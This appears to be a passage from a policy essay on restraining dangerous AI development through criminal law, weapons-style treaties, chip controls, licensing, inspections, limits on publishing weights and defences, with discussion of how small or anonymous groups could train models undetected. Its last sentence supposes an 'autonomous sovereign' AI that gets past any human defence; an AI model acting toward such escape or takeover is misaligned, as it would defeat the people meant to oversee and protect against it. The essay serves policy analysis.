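The International Criminal Court can try government leaders, but only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Building a dangerous model is none of these. The court also normally requires intention and knowledge, so recklessness would not be enough. Neither the United States nor China is a member of the court.

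Weapons treaties offer a better precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans governments from producing chemical weapons and requires each member to make it a crime for anyone on its territory, or any of its citizens abroad, to produce them. In 2004 the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

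An AI treaty built this way would make the same conduct a crime in every member country, so extradition would no longer fail for lack of a matching offence. It could also borrow the rule in the UN Convention against Torture that a country that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or consider prosecuting him. The torture convention also weakened the immunity of leaders. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, had no immunity from extradition to Spain for torture committed after all three countries had joined the convention. He never faced trial there, because the British government sent him home on health grounds.

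Governments have broken weapons treaties themselves. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. A treaty duty to criminalise would therefore probably do much more to stop Moonshot or Mistral than to stop a military laboratory.

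An agreement has some political support. The Sanders bill would make it US policy to seek one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Kimi K3 as evidence that the United States should not slow its developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

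### Small and anonymous groups

American prosecutors could charge five people training a dangerous model in a house in Ohio if they knew about the group. But developers can hide their identities for a long time. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in 2008, and nobody has established who it was.

Training a model is harder to hide than writing a program, because somebody has to buy or rent the chips. But training becomes easier to hide as it needs fewer chips, and a group can spread them across different places. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents. It did this openly, and by a rough estimate used less than a hundredth of the computation that would trigger the Sanders bill's pause. Developers who wanted to avoid detection could use the same method, although it becomes less efficient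 for larger models.

Small groups also have fewer people who might report them. If each person has a 1% chance of going to the police, as in the earlier example of 200 employees, the chance that someone in a group of five does so is only about 5%.

Police do catch members of secretive groups. In November 2026 Italy extradited Roman Khlynovskiy, a citizen of Kazakhstan, to face charges in Tennessee over extortion attacks on American hospitals and schools, according to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026). But ransomware gangs have victims who call the police, and they have to collect payments that investigators can try to trace. A group that quietly trains a model and gives it away need not hurt anyone or collect payments, so police may have no reason to look for it until someone uses the model to commit a crime.

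### Models that are already public

Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone with a fast home internet connection can download it in roughly three hours. Officials in Beijing say people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated, but even a few thousand copies would be too many to recall.

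In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA large language model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them on a public message board. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but the weights stayed in circulation.

Legislators could make it a crime to have or use such a model. A bill Josh Hawley introduced in the US Congress would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and apply the criminal penalties of export-control law to wilful violations. The Sanders bill covers acquiring a forbidden model, and during the pause it would impose, nobody could modify or fine-tune an advanced model except to disable it or remove a dangerous ability, according to Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*.

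Companies would mostly obey a ban on using models from developers whom prosecutors cannot reach. WTOP News' *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged basing a leading product on Moonshot's K2.5. Anysphere could hardly hide that from prosecutors, but a hacker with a rented server could. Other governments may also refuse to give up models they depend on. AI Singapore, a national programme, built its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

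### Why the law reaches further than it seems

AI developers outside the United States still rely on a few suppliers. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that because so few companies make specialised AI chips, governments could enforce limits through those companies, including limits built into the chips.

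A shortage of chips restricts Chinese developers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. Publishing the weights helped solve that problem, because companies with spare chips could then run K3 themselves. Moonshot also partners with Huawei, which makes AI chips in China, so its dependence on foreign suppliers may shrink.

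Developers also need customers and money. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models, and Hugging Face are American companies. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face in a recent year, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If Congress banned a model, both companies would remove it. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, and they might not want to fund a company whose leaders faced US charges.

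Those leaders would also have to avoid many countries, provided the offence was a crime there too. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited a Chinese citizen accused of helping to run investment scams from Cambodia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026).

Arresting a prominent executive can damage relations with the executive's home country, however. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at America's request, on charges that she had misled a bank about the company's business in Iran. China detained two Canadians nine days later. Meng spent nearly three years on bail in Vancouver before US prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, which they later dropped. China released the Canadians within hours of her departure. A government that wanted an AI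 agreement with China might therefore decide not to arrest Moonshot's chief executive.

### What could cover the gaps

Other measures could restrain developers whom the threat of prison doesn't deter. Criminal penalties would still be useful, because each measure depends on people who can be prosecuted, such as chip dealers or data centre staff.

| Measure | Crime that would support it | Effect of falling training costs |
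|---|---|---|
| Licences for large training runs | Training without a licence, or lying to get one | Weaken it badly, as dangerous runs shrink below any fixed limit |
| Controls on chips and data centres | Smuggling chips, or hiding who is using them | Weaken it for training, but less for running millions of copies |
| Inspections between countries | Hiding chips or falsifying records | Weaken it, because smaller sites are easier to hide |
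| Limits on publishing weights | Publishing without the required tests or waiting period | Weaken it, because more developers have something to publish |
| Defences against misuse | Skipping required safety checks, such as screening orders for DNA | Make defences more urgent, but don't stop them working |

**Licensing.** In the United States, developers currently choose whether to let the government see a frontier model before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says President Trump set up that voluntary process in June 2026. Anthropic has been lobbying for stronger rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Under its proposal, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal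 judge to block its release.

Commerce would be the only agency able to stop a release, which might shut out state officials like Florida's attorney general. A system like this would also miss a model trained in secret. The Sanders bill allows yearly changes to its computing threshold. Lowering the threshold would keep it effective for longer, but would require licenses for ever smaller projects.

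A Senate bill from April 2026 would deny every licence to export the most powerful chips to countries of concern, according to BillTrack50. Another Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop construction of AI data centres in the US. It would also ban chip exports to any country without comparable protections, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Sanders's Senate office. The export ban would give other governments a reason to pass similar laws, though at first it might cut off most US allies.

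Chip controls delay developers less as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take fewer than 500 in three years. The controls may also speed up these improvements. Moonshot says it raised its computing efficiency by 250% despite limited hardware.

**Inspections and a deal with China.** *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the United States can't expect China to slow down while trying to keep it permanently short of chips. China would give up its best chance of catching up through better methods and get nothing in return. LawAI would offer China equal access to chips in exchange for joint limits, including a ban on using AI to improve AI. It accepts that Chinese models might then equal or overtake American ones, and compares this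 with the nuclear treaties that gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal arsenals.

Each country would have to check that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres and compare each centre's electricity use with its declared work. A limit on the number of chips would be easier to check than a ban on a kind of research, because the same data centre can run both permitted and forbidden experiments. Both governments could agree to imprison anyone who deceived the inspectors and to protect anyone who talked to them. Those measures would do little to prevent deception that a government had ordered, so inspectors would also need their own access to military sites, which neither government would grant easily.

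**Publishing weights.** Legislators could make it a crime to publish a model's weights before required tests are done or a waiting period ends. For example, a developer might have to offer a model to defenders for six months before publishing its weights, to give them a head start on attackers. In the United States, the developer might argue that this violates its right to free speech, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Weights are less like speech because people can't read them, but no court appears to have settled the question. The rule would also need Chinese support, since the strongest open models come from Chinese companies.

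**Defences.** Once a dangerous model is public, people have to protect whatever it might attack. Software companies can fix flaws faster, and hospitals can keep copies of their records offline. Many companies that make DNA to order already check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and a law could make it a crime to skip that check. These precautions work even if nobody knows who trained the model or where it is running. They offer little protection against an autonomous sovereign, which might get past any defence people had prepared.
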